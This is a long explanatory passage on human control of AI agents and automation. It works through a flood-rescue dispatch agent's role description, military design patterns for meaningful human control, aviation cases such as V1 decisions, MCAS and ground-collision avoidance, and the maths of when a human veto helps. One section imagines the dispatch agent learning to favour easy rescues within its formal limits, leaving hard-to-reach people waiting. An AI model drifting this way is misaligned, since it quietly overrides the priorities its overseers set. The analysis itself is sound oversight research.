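| Limits | It may not send a crew into water flowing faster than three metres a second, or send a crew that has worked more than ten hours. It may not recall a crew that has reached the people in danger. If two calls of the highest priority compete for one crew, it must leave the choice to the duty officer. |
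| Duty to report | It sends the duty officer every assignment, with the reason, at once. It raises an alarm if a call has waited 15 minutes or a river gauge stops reporting. |
| Who may overrule it | The duty officer may change any assignment. A crew leader may refuse an assignment or break it off if it endangers the crew, and must tell the officer why. |
| When its authority lapses | When the flood alert ends; after 12 hours, unless the duty officer renews it; or at once if the gauges fail or it loses contact with the control room for five minutes. Crews then finish the rescue in hand and take orders from the duty officer. |
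| Who answers | The duty officer, for the choices the agent leaves to her and for her own changes. The crew leaders, for how they carry out a rescue. The head of operations, for the priorities, the limits and the decision to use the agent. |

This is a fairly thorough description, but each line needs checking against three tests: tracking, tracing, and the match of ability, authority and responsibility.

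The line on decisions ranks people's reasons in a way the agent can use. Whether the agent tracks those reasons depends on its information about the danger, which comes mostly from the calls. A family on an upper floor that rings five times may look more urgent than a man in a basement flat who rang once before water damaged his phone. If the agent treats repeated calls as a sign of danger, it will send the boat to the wrong address while trying to apply the right priorities.

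The agent could message any phone in the county, but the line on whom it may instruct limits its authority. That line is sound for the crews, because the service employs them and can direct them. Tracing is less secure with the volunteers. A volunteer might mistake a request from the control room for an order and row into dangerous water, and the service and the volunteer could each believe the other had made the decision.

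Software can enforce the limits on water speed and working hours. The rule about competing calls is harder to enforce because it is meant to leave a moral choice to a human. Van Diggelen and colleagues argued in their 2023 chapter that humans must make all the moral decisions in a team, which they defined as decisions that affect human values, such as physical safety. By this definition, nearly every dispatch is a moral decision because it determines who has to wait.

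Van Diggelen and colleagues do allow a machine to carry out a moral decision that people have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship the crew selected. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound has to interpret more, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret even more. They accept that there is no sharp boundary along this range.

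The flood agent moves along the same range from call to call. When it sends a boat to a man on the roof of a sinking car, it carries out the priorities the head of operations set. But if a caller says that her house has a loft and her mother can't climb the ladder, the agent has to decide whether they have a way to climb higher. Nobody made that decision in advance, and it may determine whether they come first or third.

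The duty to report helps the officer notice such cases if she has time to read the reports. The line on overruling gives each person power over what they know best, because the crew leader can see the water and the officer can see all the calls and crews. Both still depend on the radio. A leader whose radio has failed can refuse to enter a street but cannot tell the officer, who will believe help is on the way.

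The line on when the agent's authority lapses protects tracking, because an agent without gauge readings no longer responds to changes in the river. However, it damages the match between the officer's ability and her responsibility, because when the gauges fail she suddenly has to direct twelve crews herself, perhaps with sixty calls still open. The service would ask less of her if it gave each crew a district to search by itself until she could take over.

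The last line names the people who are accountable, but tracing also requires that they understand the agent. The head of operations may have signed the description without knowing that the agent treats repeated calls as a sign of danger. The supplier's engineers may know this and assume he does too. To pass the test, the service would have to make sure he learns about the agent's weaknesses before he signs, for example by running the agent on records of past floods with the engineers present.

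### Five ready-made ways to divide control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns that designers can reuse instead of working out every division of roles from scratch. The paper was written for armed forces, and the right-hand column applies each pattern to the flood.

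| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need most | In the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine while it acts | Awareness of the current situation | One officer watches every assignment and changes it where necessary |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Several people do this together | A complete picture among them, though nobody needs all of it | Three officers each watch one district and share what they see |
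| 3. Prior | People give precise instructions and the machine carries them out later | The ability to imagine what may happen | Officers decide beforehand which crew goes to which street at which water level |
| 4. Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses the actions | The same, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | The agent has the goal of reaching people in rising water as soon as possible |
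| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machine work together, coordinating when they need to | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Officers and the agent plan together and pass tasks back and forth |

The Reaper, an armed drone that its crew flies from the ground, is an example of distributed control. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together at the control station, while a mission coordinator oversees the operation and an analyst helps interpret the pictures. None of them sees everything, so control depends on how well they communicate.

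The third pattern comes closest to a role description that works without intervention, and it shows how step 4 can fail. Someone plans a drone's route over a village so that it avoids the sacred buildings. If a funeral procession then crosses the route, the drone will keep to its role and fly over it, even though the instructions no longer match what the person would want. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people may lose control in such a case because they failed to anticipate what would happen.

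Shortening the time over which people have to predict events can reduce this risk. The Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of a particular type of radar and then attacks it, can search for at most two hours. Its makers also did not design it for highly unpredictable places such as cities. The 12-hour limit on the flood agent's authority also shortens the period people have to predict, although a river can change a great deal in that time.

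Goal-based control requires less detailed instructions but more knowledge of the machine. Drivers use it when they enter a destination into a navigation system. They don't need to know how the software calculates a route, because they know that it keeps to the roads and obeys basic traffic rules. Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with the fictional drones in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which hunt people using photographs of their faces. No operator could predict what such a drone would do if it met someone who looked like the target, or if the target were standing in a crowd. Trusting the manufacturer would not be enough either, because the manufacturer is too far from the event to have made the decision about it.

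In the fifth pattern, the human has to stay ready to join in, without watching the machine constantly or leaving it alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers searching a house with two dog-shaped robots that scout ahead and alert the soldiers to what they find. They judged this kind of control "not yet feasible" with the AI of the time, because machines showed only the beginnings of teamwork.

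The five patterns are a selection from 27 possible combinations. Van Diggelen and colleagues give designers three options each for what people control, when they control it and who controls it. They advise against using a higher-numbered pattern without a compelling reason, partly because these patterns make it harder to say who is responsible. Control by many people spreads responsibility among them, and indirect control gives the person who set the goal a chance to evade responsibility.

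Good reasons for a higher number include a fast pace, poor communications and too many machines to watch, while high risk and unpredictable conditions are reasons for a lower one. A flood has all of these features, so no single pattern suits it. The description above combines several patterns by giving the agent a goal and fixed limits while letting the officer change each assignment. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend much the same mixture in their 2023 chapter, with people making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and adjusting them at the last minute.

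Van Diggelen's 2023 summary of *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* also describes a "mixed control" pattern, in which the machine does the routine work and the human takes over when they detect that a situation calls for a moral decision. This relies heavily on the human detecting such situations. The officer would have to pick out the call about the mother and the ladder from dozens of others that look routine.

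### When the situation no longer fits the roles

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) warn in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that a static allocation of tasks may become less and less effective when conditions change quickly. In a flood, for example, roles that suit the first hour may not suit the fifth. Their warning is an informed judgement based on earlier research and two expert workshops, not an experimental result.

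Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, describe a disaster much like the flood, in which police, firefighters and rescue services work alongside drones, robots and a control-room assistant. Standard procedures cover routine situations. In new situations, Hagemann and colleagues want decision authority to shift among humans and agents as events require.

They still want to keep fixed roles. They argue that a large mixed team needs a hierarchy, because there would be chaos if every member communicated with every other and acted as they liked. If 30 people and agents all talked to one another, there would be 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 lines of communication, compared with 29 if everybody reported to one coordinator. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also treats clear roles and flexible ones as complementary, since a team needs some structure to adapt without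 confusion.

A defender of role descriptions can answer that a description may specify in advance how roles will change. Suppose a bridge collapses and cuts the cable connecting the control room to the six crews on the east bank. The description could make the most experienced leader on the east bank the dispatcher there if this happens. Neerincx and colleagues recommend preparing such "plays", an idea borrowed from sports teams, which rehearse coordinated moves and can then start one with a word. They also recommend work agreements that adjust how much an agent may do, and how much it must report, as circumstances change.

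This answer covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. For all the others, the description needs a line that names who decides when no other line applies. In the flood, this could be the duty officer or, if nobody can reach her, the crew leader on the spot. The service then does not have to foresee every event, but the agent and the crews still have to recognise when their instructions don't cover the situation, which the drone over the funeral procession had no means of doing. A fixed document can only partly answer the further question of how control should pass from one party to another from moment to moment.

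### Blame without power

A role description can also make matters worse by turning someone into a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for a person who takes the blame when a system fails. Elish pointed out that a car's crumple zone protects the person inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the person's expense.

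One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed it was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many accounts nevertheless blamed operator error. The operators had the controls and the responsibility, but they didn't have accurate information about the valve.

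Written roles make it easier to assign blame, fairly or not. If the head of operations added "the duty officer is responsible for all assignments", an inquiry could assign blame just by looking up who was on duty. That officer would answer for every boat the agent sent, including those it sent while she was dealing with another call. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument would still hold, because the roles would be clear, people would have written them, and she would have signed.

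Her signature may not mean much, because an officer who refuses to sign may lose her post. Acceptance supports the argument only if people can object to a role without being punished and somebody considers the objection.

The reply to this objection is that responsibility must come with matching power, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require. For each thing the officer is responsible for, the service can check this by asking what she could have done, by when, and with what information. If there is no good answer, the responsibility belongs to someone else, usually the person who set the rule or bought the system. It cannot pass to the agent, since Gonzalez and colleagues and Lou and colleagues agree that an AI system cannot bear responsibility.

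This reply is right in principle, but the people who write role descriptions often have a conflict of interest, because any responsibility taken off someone else would return to them. The head of operations has a reason to list many responsibilities for the officer and few for himself. A union, an insurer or a regulator could check the document without sharing that interest.

Explanations from the agent can add to the problem. The findings in Verhagen's *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) suggest that people who worked with agents on morally sensitive tasks took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. This is welcome if they can act on the explanation. But if the officer reads that a boat will probably arrive too late and she has no other boat to send, the explanation adds to her burden without giving her more control.

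### Skill and time on paper

The duty officer's role may match her authority exactly and still require more than she can do. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision up to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They add that repeated approval requests can become a burden.

A reasonable role can become impossible even if its description stays the same. Suppose the agent leaves one call in five to the officer, and each of these choices takes her five minutes. On a quiet night with ten calls an hour, she spends ten minutes of every hour on them. At the height of the flood there are 90 calls an hour, so 18 choices reach her, but she can make only 12. The backlog grows by six cases an hour. After three hours, 18 cases are waiting, and a new case has to wait an hour and a half, although the people in it are by definition in the greatest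 danger.

In practice she would probably speed up, and her decisions would suffer. According to earlier research summarised by Neerincx and colleagues, people under pressure narrow their attention to whatever stands out and act on less evidence, and stress can make them stick to their first choice. Experts cope better because they have learned rules of thumb that often work well under uncertainty. More worryingly, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* suggests in its discussion of decision fatigue that people with too much information may hand their work to an available machine and stop feeling responsible for it. If the officer did this, she would still be formally responsible for the decisions.

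The defender's best answer is to treat skill and time as conditions of the role, much as a pilot's licence is a condition of flying. The service could require the officer to practise with the agent, and could bring in a second officer once calls pass a certain level. Two officers could make 24 choices an hour, enough for the 18 that arrive. They would also have to tell each other what they were doing, as in the distributed control pattern.

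Reducing the agent's authority when the officer is overloaded would make the overload worse by sending her even more calls. Verhagen's results suggest that people prefer more involvement to greater autonomy for the agent, but a service should be careful about adding checks for that reason alone, because each one takes time from the officer's other decisions.

Gonzalez and colleagues advise teams to measure their teamwork as well as their results, including how evenly they share the workload and how often they recover from errors. They warn that much of the evidence on human-AI teams comes from laboratory studies, small trials and early prototypes. A service therefore has to time its own officers under realistic conditions rather than take the five minutes for each choice from a published study.

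### Agents that change

An employer can usually rely on a human recruit to understand the purpose behind a job description. An AI agent's written role, however, may have no effect on its behaviour unless engineers turn it into instructions, access rights or tests. If the agent keeps learning, an accurate description may also become wrong within months.

*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that theories of control, including meaningful human control, often assume that a system's "decision policy" (the rule by which it gets from a situation to an action) has fairly firm bounds and stays the same over time. To control a system, people need to anticipate what it will do, which is harder if the system can pursue open-ended goals and change how it pursues them.

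Suppose the rescue service lets its agent learn from how quickly crews report that a rescue is complete. Within each priority class, the agent gradually comes to favour easy cases, because crews finish them sooner. It sends boats to people on garage roofs and leaves a wheelchair user on the fourth floor until later. The agent follows the priority order, instructs only its own crews and reports every assignment, so it stays within its role even though nobody decided that people who are hard to rescue should wait longest.

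The example is a serious problem for step 4 because the limits in a role specify what an agent may not do, but not how it chooses among the permitted actions. Even an honest and complete description of the agent's authority therefore does not describe how it will behave within those limits.

Part of the remedy is to stop the agent from learning during a flood and to let its authority lapse whenever the supplier changes the software. The service would renew the authority only after testing the new version on past floods, checking especially who had to wait. AWS advises reviewing an agent's job description every quarter or when business requirements change. That is sensible for the document, but a change in the agent is an equally good reason for a review. Engineers should also enforce the firm limits outside the agent, so that the dispatch system rejects an order to a crew that has worked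 eleven hours, whatever the agent has learned.

Frozen software can still behave unexpectedly, because the tests cannot cover every kind of call. The service has to compare the assignments with its priorities during the flood as well as before it, and someone must be able to step in if the assignments no longer match those priorities.

### What a signature can create

Some lines of a role description become true because someone with the authority to do so signs them. If the head of operations writes that the duty officer may change any assignment, she may do so from that moment. He can also give the agent authority over the crews, set a time when that authority ends, and decide in advance whose decision prevails when the officer and the agent disagree. Settling whose decision prevails is useful because the tracking condition leaves that question open. A crew leader who refuses to enter a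 flooded street can point to the line that permits refusal.

Other lines are true only if conditions outside the document make them so. The document can say that the officer decides each difficult case within five minutes and that the agent follows an order of priority, but she may not have five minutes, and the agent may fail to recognise a man in a basement. The argument for role descriptions goes wrong at step 5 because it treats an agent that has permission to act as one that people control. The document gives the agent permission, but controlling it takes trained people with enough time, a radio that works, and an agent whose behaviour somebody has tested and can still correct.

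If all of that is in place, an assignment can be under human control even though nobody intervened in it, so the conclusion is sometimes true. The rescue service can check this with an exercise before the flood season. It could play the agent five calls from the dry family and one from the basement, put 90 calls an hour through the control room, and switch off the gauges without telling the officer when. Each line of the role descriptions that fails needs more staff, better equipment, different software or a smaller role for the agent, and some lines will also need to be assigned to someone else.

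## Joint tasks in which there is no time to ask

A rescue boat is heading up a flooded valley when a gauge upstream registers a surge. The water will reach the boat in 40 seconds. The crew needs 30 seconds to get to the bank, so somebody has to order them there within the next 10. The dispatching agent needs one second to work this out. The duty officer needs about 20, because she has to find the gauge on her screen and rule out a faulty reading. The agent can therefore give the order in time only if it does so before she has formed an opinion.

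A time-critical joint task is work that people and agents share and in which a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, or worse. Such tasks expose a conflict between the agent's authority and the human's right to override it. If a human can always override the agent, its decisions hold only until somebody objects, and its authority seems nominal. But if the agent's decision must stand, the human can only watch and doesn't seem to have real control.

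Authority and override are compatible when there is enough time. A magistrate has real authority even though a higher court can overturn her rulings, because people have to obey them in the meantime and the higher court needs a reason to step in. An agent can have authority in the same sense if its decisions take effect without confirmation and people overrule it only for good reason.

To see how much time is enough, let T be the time between the event and the last moment at which acting is still useful. Let a be the time the agent needs to choose an action, and h the time a human needs to judge that choice. The agent can announce its choice, wait for an objection and still act in time if

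a + h ≤ T

On the river, a + h is 21 seconds and T is 10 seconds. The officer would be too late even if she decided alone, so the service must give up either her check or the timely order.

Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, describe the same problem as a lack of ability. They define capability so that a person who lacks the resources for an act does not have it at all. In their example, a driver could steer around a slowing car only with enough time. By this definition, the duty officer has no override of the order to the boat, rather than a weak one.

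### Agents that do not wait

Hagemann and colleagues would give up the human check when there is no time to ask a human. They hold that agents need both the competence and the authority to make decisions when they are due, without waiting for instructions, especially in extreme environments. One of their examples is a crew on Mars, who would spend most of their time in a habitat to avoid radiation while artificial agents regulated the oxygen, temperature and light. In an emergency, the crew might be asleep, and mission control could not approve a change to the oxygen supply in time because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars.

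Authority would shift between people and agents as the situation changed, and an agent that could not cope with something new would turn to the others for help. Much of the coordination would need no messages. For instance, a robot that saw an astronaut reach a certain point in an experiment could get the next materials ready. Hagemann and colleagues also cite research on crisis teams in which the best performers spent more time sharing information and less time deciding on a plan. If the duty officer and the agent have already agreed what a surge means for a boat, they have little left to discuss in the last ten seconds.

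The article by Hagemann and colleagues is a perspective piece and does not test a team in which authority shifts. It also leaves open who decides that authority has shifted. If the agent decides, it can give itself authority over people, but if a human decides, the agent must again wait for a person. Emergencies are often poorly defined, and in their more cautious conclusion, Hagemann and colleagues expect engineers to build abilities such as situation awareness and decision-making into machines only to a limited extent, for use as tools in well-defined environments.

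Neerincx and colleagues also want the division of work to change with urgency, but they recommend almost the opposite division, in which the agent handles routine tasks so that people can attend to urgent ones immediately. They cite a study in a real command-and-control setting that found significant gains in efficiency from this approach. The two recommendations fit different values of T. Freeing a person to attend to an urgent call can help a lot when she has five minutes to act, but it doesn't help her judge a river gauge in nine seconds.

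### Keeping the last word for the human

In aviation, Charles Billings of NASA and the engineer David Woods held the opposing principle that the human must remain the final authority over automation, and that only the human may decide when a function passes between human and machine. They reasoned that pilots are responsible for the outcome of a flight, and that people who are responsible for an outcome must be in command of it.

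The principle was also a response to accidents. Billings (1991) reports in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground declined sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings in 1975. These warnings only advised the pilots, who still flew the aircraft. But Billings also describes accidents that seemed to result from the way crews and automation worked together. An Indian Airlines A320 crashed while landing at Bangalore because its automation, though operating as designed, was in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

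Billings also discusses crashes at Detroit and Dallas. Both crews should have checked before takeoff that the aircraft was correctly set up, but apparently they did not, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Designers had meant the warning as a backup, but after years of reliable service pilots had come to treat such devices as the main safeguard. Both crews had final authority throughout, so the crashes are a good reason to keep pilots involved in the task but a weaker reason to think that final authority keeps people safe.

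Inagaki adds a practical reason for caution about machines that can change who does what. A computer may fail because of a hardware fault, a software error or bad data, so if it can take over a function by itself, the operators may have to monitor it constantly on top of their own work.

The main objection, which Inagaki takes from the engineer William Rouse, is that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it. A pilot who has enough attention left to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the task without it. If only the pilot could call on the aid, it would go unused in the cases it was built for.

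Inagaki places the boundary of the principle between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, because from level 6 the computer acts unless someone vetoes it. This is too strict, because a human who has enough time to veto an action still makes the final decision. A committee of the US National Research Council took a more graded view of future air traffic control. It recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted controllers to make most of the decisions, with less automation for riskier ones. That advice is hard to follow when a very risky decision must be made within a second.

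### One second on the runway

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating for takeoff, the crew must either stop or continue into the air on the remaining engine. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the length of the runway. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing, because an aircraft that tries to stop might run off the end of the runway.

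The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time the pilot must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. At a V1 of 140 knots, the aircraft travels 72 metres for every second the pilot hesitates.

Inagaki published a probability model of this decision in 2000. A method for comparing people with automation that Sheridan and Parasuraman published in the same year considered only how accurate each was, as Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out, whereas Inagaki also took account of whether the response came in time. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, sets out the assumptions:

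- A sensor triggers the alert, and the alert may be false.
- The pilot may judge the alert to be true, judge it to be false, or hesitate. Each can happen whether the alert is actually true or false.
- A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies. The trustful policy is to assume that the engine has failed, and the distrustful policy is to assume that it is working.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and have to dump fuel and land again. It may stop for no reason. Or the pilot may try to stop after V1 and overrun the runway.

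The model then compares the expected loss once an alert has sounded for three possible decision-makers: an automated system, a pilot with the trustful policy and a pilot with the distrustful policy. The result depends on when the alert sounds.

| When the alert sounds | Who can still begin to stop by V1 | Expected losses, smallest first | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and machine | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, machine | The pilot |
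| Near V1 | The machine, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the machine's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the machine's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Even closer to V1 | Nobody | Machine, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot | The machine |

Invented numbers can show how the order might reverse. Suppose 20 out of 100 alerts are false. Far below V1, a machine that stops at every alert makes 20 unnecessary stops. A pilot who recognises half of the false alerts, and never dismisses a true one, makes only 10, because the pilot's judgement adds information. When it is too late to stop, the aircraft should continue whether the alert is true or false, so a machine that always continues makes no mistakes and a pilot's hesitation can only do harm. A pilot who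 brakes in two of the 100 cases risks two overruns.

This also suggests why distrusting the alert works better than trusting it close to V1. By the time a hesitating pilot decides to believe the alert, it is probably too late to stop safely. A pilot who disbelieves it continues the takeoff, which is the right choice even if the pilot is wrong about the alert.

Inagaki concludes that authority over the decision must pass between the pilot and the computer according to the situation. This follows mathematically from the model's assumptions, so it holds only if they do. They allow for a faulty sensor but not for a fault in the computer that acts on its signal. An airline would have to account for that risk before giving a computer control of the throttles, and airlines have left the decision with their pilots.

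The hesitation assumed in the model also occurs in practice. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating over a rejected takeoff at low speed because he was trying to diagnose the fault, when the procedure required an immediate, rehearsed response. He recommends that crews discuss such threats, including any recent repairs to the aircraft, before the flight.

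Better displays might also help. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. In the model, a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" removes the difference between pilot and machine when it is too late for either to stop. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a flight simulator in 1999, varying the display, the moment of the alert and the division of authority. Either the humans had full authority, or the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it calculated that a human could no longer begin to stop before V1.

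The clearer display helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority. Nobody did when the computer could take over. Inagaki does not report the number of participants or overruns, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Still, the result is evidence that good advice is not always enough, because some people were shown the right answer and acted on it too late or not at all.

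The computer had real authority in this experiment, but only over one action, continuing the takeoff, at a moment when no human could have stopped safely. The override the pilot lost could only have caused an overrun. Authority and override therefore conflict less than they first appear to, provided that each party has authority over the part of the task it can perform. Someone must still set the point at which authority passes, and a wrongly calculated V1 would put that point in the wrong place.

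### Who should trigger the change

In laboratory experiments, people usually do several tasks at once, such as managing resources, monitoring a system and keeping a moving marker on target. The experimenters compare people who decide when to hand a task to the automation with people for whom the computer decides. Inagaki reviews several of these experiments, and some found better results when the person decided, while others found better results when the computer did.

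Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to automate the tracking task. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the change without asking. But Harris and colleagues (1994) found that letting people choose could be less beneficial than letting the computer choose when workload rose suddenly or unexpectedly. Another experiment by the same group found that tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they should have. Both findings fit Rouse's objection, since operators most need relief when they are tired or suddenly overloaded.

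A simulation of a nuclear reactor shows that the best arrangement also depends on what people want from it. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) modelled the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a steam generator. Part of the procedure is to shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe by sending a command to a valve, operating the valve and checking its position. They compared automation at level 5 (the operator approves), level 6 (the operator can veto) and level 7 (the operator is told afterwards).

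They ran the simulation many times with different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator. Inagaki does not explain why level 7 was slower, although the automation did not have to wait for a veto. It may have been slower because an error takes longer to correct after the action than before it. The simulation included no real operators, so its results depend on how well the software represents people's workload. It does show that the best level, even for one valve, depends on whether it matters more to shut the valve quickly or to leave the operator with attention for the rest of the emergency.

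Transferring control can also cause problems. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that switching too often disrupted performance. A transfer is dangerous if one party doesn't notice or accept it. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally instructed the automation to abandon the landing and climb. He then decided to land anyway but did not cancel the instruction correctly. The automation treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and corrected for it by pitching the aircraft up more strongly, so he pushed harder. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people.

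The Nagoya accident shows the danger of shifting authority without making the shift obvious. The pilot had authority to land, but the automation was carrying out an instruction he had given. Both continued, and the automation did not treat the pilot's force on the controls as an override.

Inagaki has proposed an extra level, 6.5, for emergencies in which an automatic action is indispensable. The computer acts without waiting for a veto, but tells the human what it is doing as it begins. The computer would still make the decision, but telling the human should reduce the risk that they unknowingly work against it at the controls.

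### Collision warnings and automatic recoveries

The collision avoidance system in airliners leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. Inagaki explains that it issues its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. If both aircraft carry the system, it coordinates their manoeuvres so that one climbs while the other descends. A pilot who disregards the instruction can undermine the decision made in the other aircraft. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. One crew followed the system's instruction to descend. The other crew received an instruction to climb, but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. The crew's freedom to disregard the system was of little value when they did not know what instruction the other aircraft had received. International rules now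 make clear that pilots should follow the system if it conflicts with the controller. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, and the pilots can disconnect it.

Car drivers have less time and usually less training. A collision warning may come only a few seconds before the impact. Inagaki and Furukawa (2004) simulated drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, when that car braked too sharply for the system's ordinary braking to handle. They compared three designs: a warning alone, a warning followed by automatic emergency braking if the driver did not respond, and a warning with emergency braking at the same moment. The warning alone led to significantly more accidents than either of the others. The simulated drivers became less attentive after a long, peaceful journey and needed time to recognise what was happening.

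Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft goes further than the airliner system. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Inagaki described this design when it was still new. The US Air Force began to install it in its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive.

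A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick, so the computer has real authority but the human has the final say. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can press the switch, while an unconscious pilot, who needs the computer to act, cannot. The ability to object therefore distinguishes the two cases almost perfectly. Some researchers want to extend the idea. The University of Illinois's *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the automation watches the pilot and steps in when necessary, rather than the other way around.

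The same kind of authority can be disastrous if the computer is wrong and the crew cannot stop it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Mumaw, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and others attribute both accidents to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS. The pilots were conscious, knew that the aircraft was doing the wrong thing and had switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used. But MCAS reactivated after they corrected it, and they had to find the cause while several alarms went off at once.

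The fighter system and MCAS both took control without the pilot's approval, and pilots could stop both. The fighter system performs a single, recognisable manoeuvre, which the pilot can stop with one switch. The MAX crews had to diagnose the fault before they could choose the right remedy, so they needed much longer to respond than the designers had assumed.

### When a veto does more good than harm

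A short calculation shows the structure these cases share. Suppose an agent's action is right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q. A human with a veto cancels a share c of the wrong actions and a share f of the right ones. Let W be the loss when a wrong action goes ahead, and M the loss when the human cancels a right one.

Without a veto, the expected loss per action is (1 − q)W. With a veto, only the wrong actions that the human misses go ahead, but the human also cancels some right ones, so the expected loss is

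(1 − q)(1 − c)W + qfM

The veto helps if it lowers the expected loss, which is the case only if

(1 − q)cW > qfM

The left side is the harm that the veto prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

In an invented example, an agent is right 95 per cent of the time, and a human cancels 60 per cent of its wrong actions and 10 per cent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the human cancels 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. If the loss from a wrong action (W) and the loss from cancelling a right one (M) are both 1, the veto prevents a loss of 0.03 per action and causes a loss of 0.095, so it does more harm than good. If W is 10 and M is still 1, the veto prevents a loss of 0.3 and causes the same 0.095, so it is worth having. The loss prevented equals the loss caused when W is a little more than three times M.

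The agent in this example makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one. If cancelling a right action does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, the human's power to cancel helps on balance only if the human is more than 19 times as likely to cancel a wrong action as a right one. The human here is only six times as likely. The threshold rises with the agent's accuracy, reaching 99 for an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time.

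Which error is worse matters just as much. A wrong order to the rescue boat sends the crew to the bank unnecessarily and makes a caller wait longer, but if a right order is cancelled, the surge hits the boat. M is then greater than W, and a hurried veto is likely to do harm. When an agent proposes to shut down the power to a hospital wing because a sensor has detected smoke, a wrong shutdown may be far worse than a short delay, so a veto by someone who can look into the corridor is valuable even if she sometimes cancels a justified shutdown.

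The fighter pilot's switch passes the test for a different reason. An unconscious pilot cannot cancel the recovery, so f is close to zero in the cases where recovery matters most. If the losses are equal and the other figures stay the same, a veto helps as long as f is below about 3 per cent.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the veto takes no time. If the agent has to wait for a possible objection, every action incurs a loss D from the delay, and the condition becomes (1 − q)cW > qfM + D. In the example with W = 10, the veto is worth having only if D is below 0.205 per action. For a bank transfer due the next morning, D is practically zero. For the boat, a wait of 20 seconds could do as much harm as giving no order at all.

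A service can reduce the delay by giving the veto to someone else. The duty officer needs 20 seconds to judge the order, but the crew leader may need only three to see that the nearest bank is a collapsing wall and steer for the other side. With the agent's one second, that makes four of the ten seconds available. The crew leader cannot check the river gauge, so his veto covers only the part of the decision he can judge by sight.

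The quantities are also not independent. People pay less attention to a reliable machine, so c tends to fall as q rises. Inagaki reports a driving experiment with 20 students who used adaptive cruise control. In seven consecutive trials, an alert correctly warned them when the car ahead was braking too sharply for the system to cope. In the next trial the car braked just as sharply but no alert came, and they reacted significantly later. Suppose that the agent in the example improves from 95 to 99 per cent, and the human's share of caught errors falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Even with W = 10, the veto now prevents a loss of 0.03 and causes one of 0.099. The veto was worth having before the agent improved and now does more harm than good, although the agent and the human together may still do better than before.

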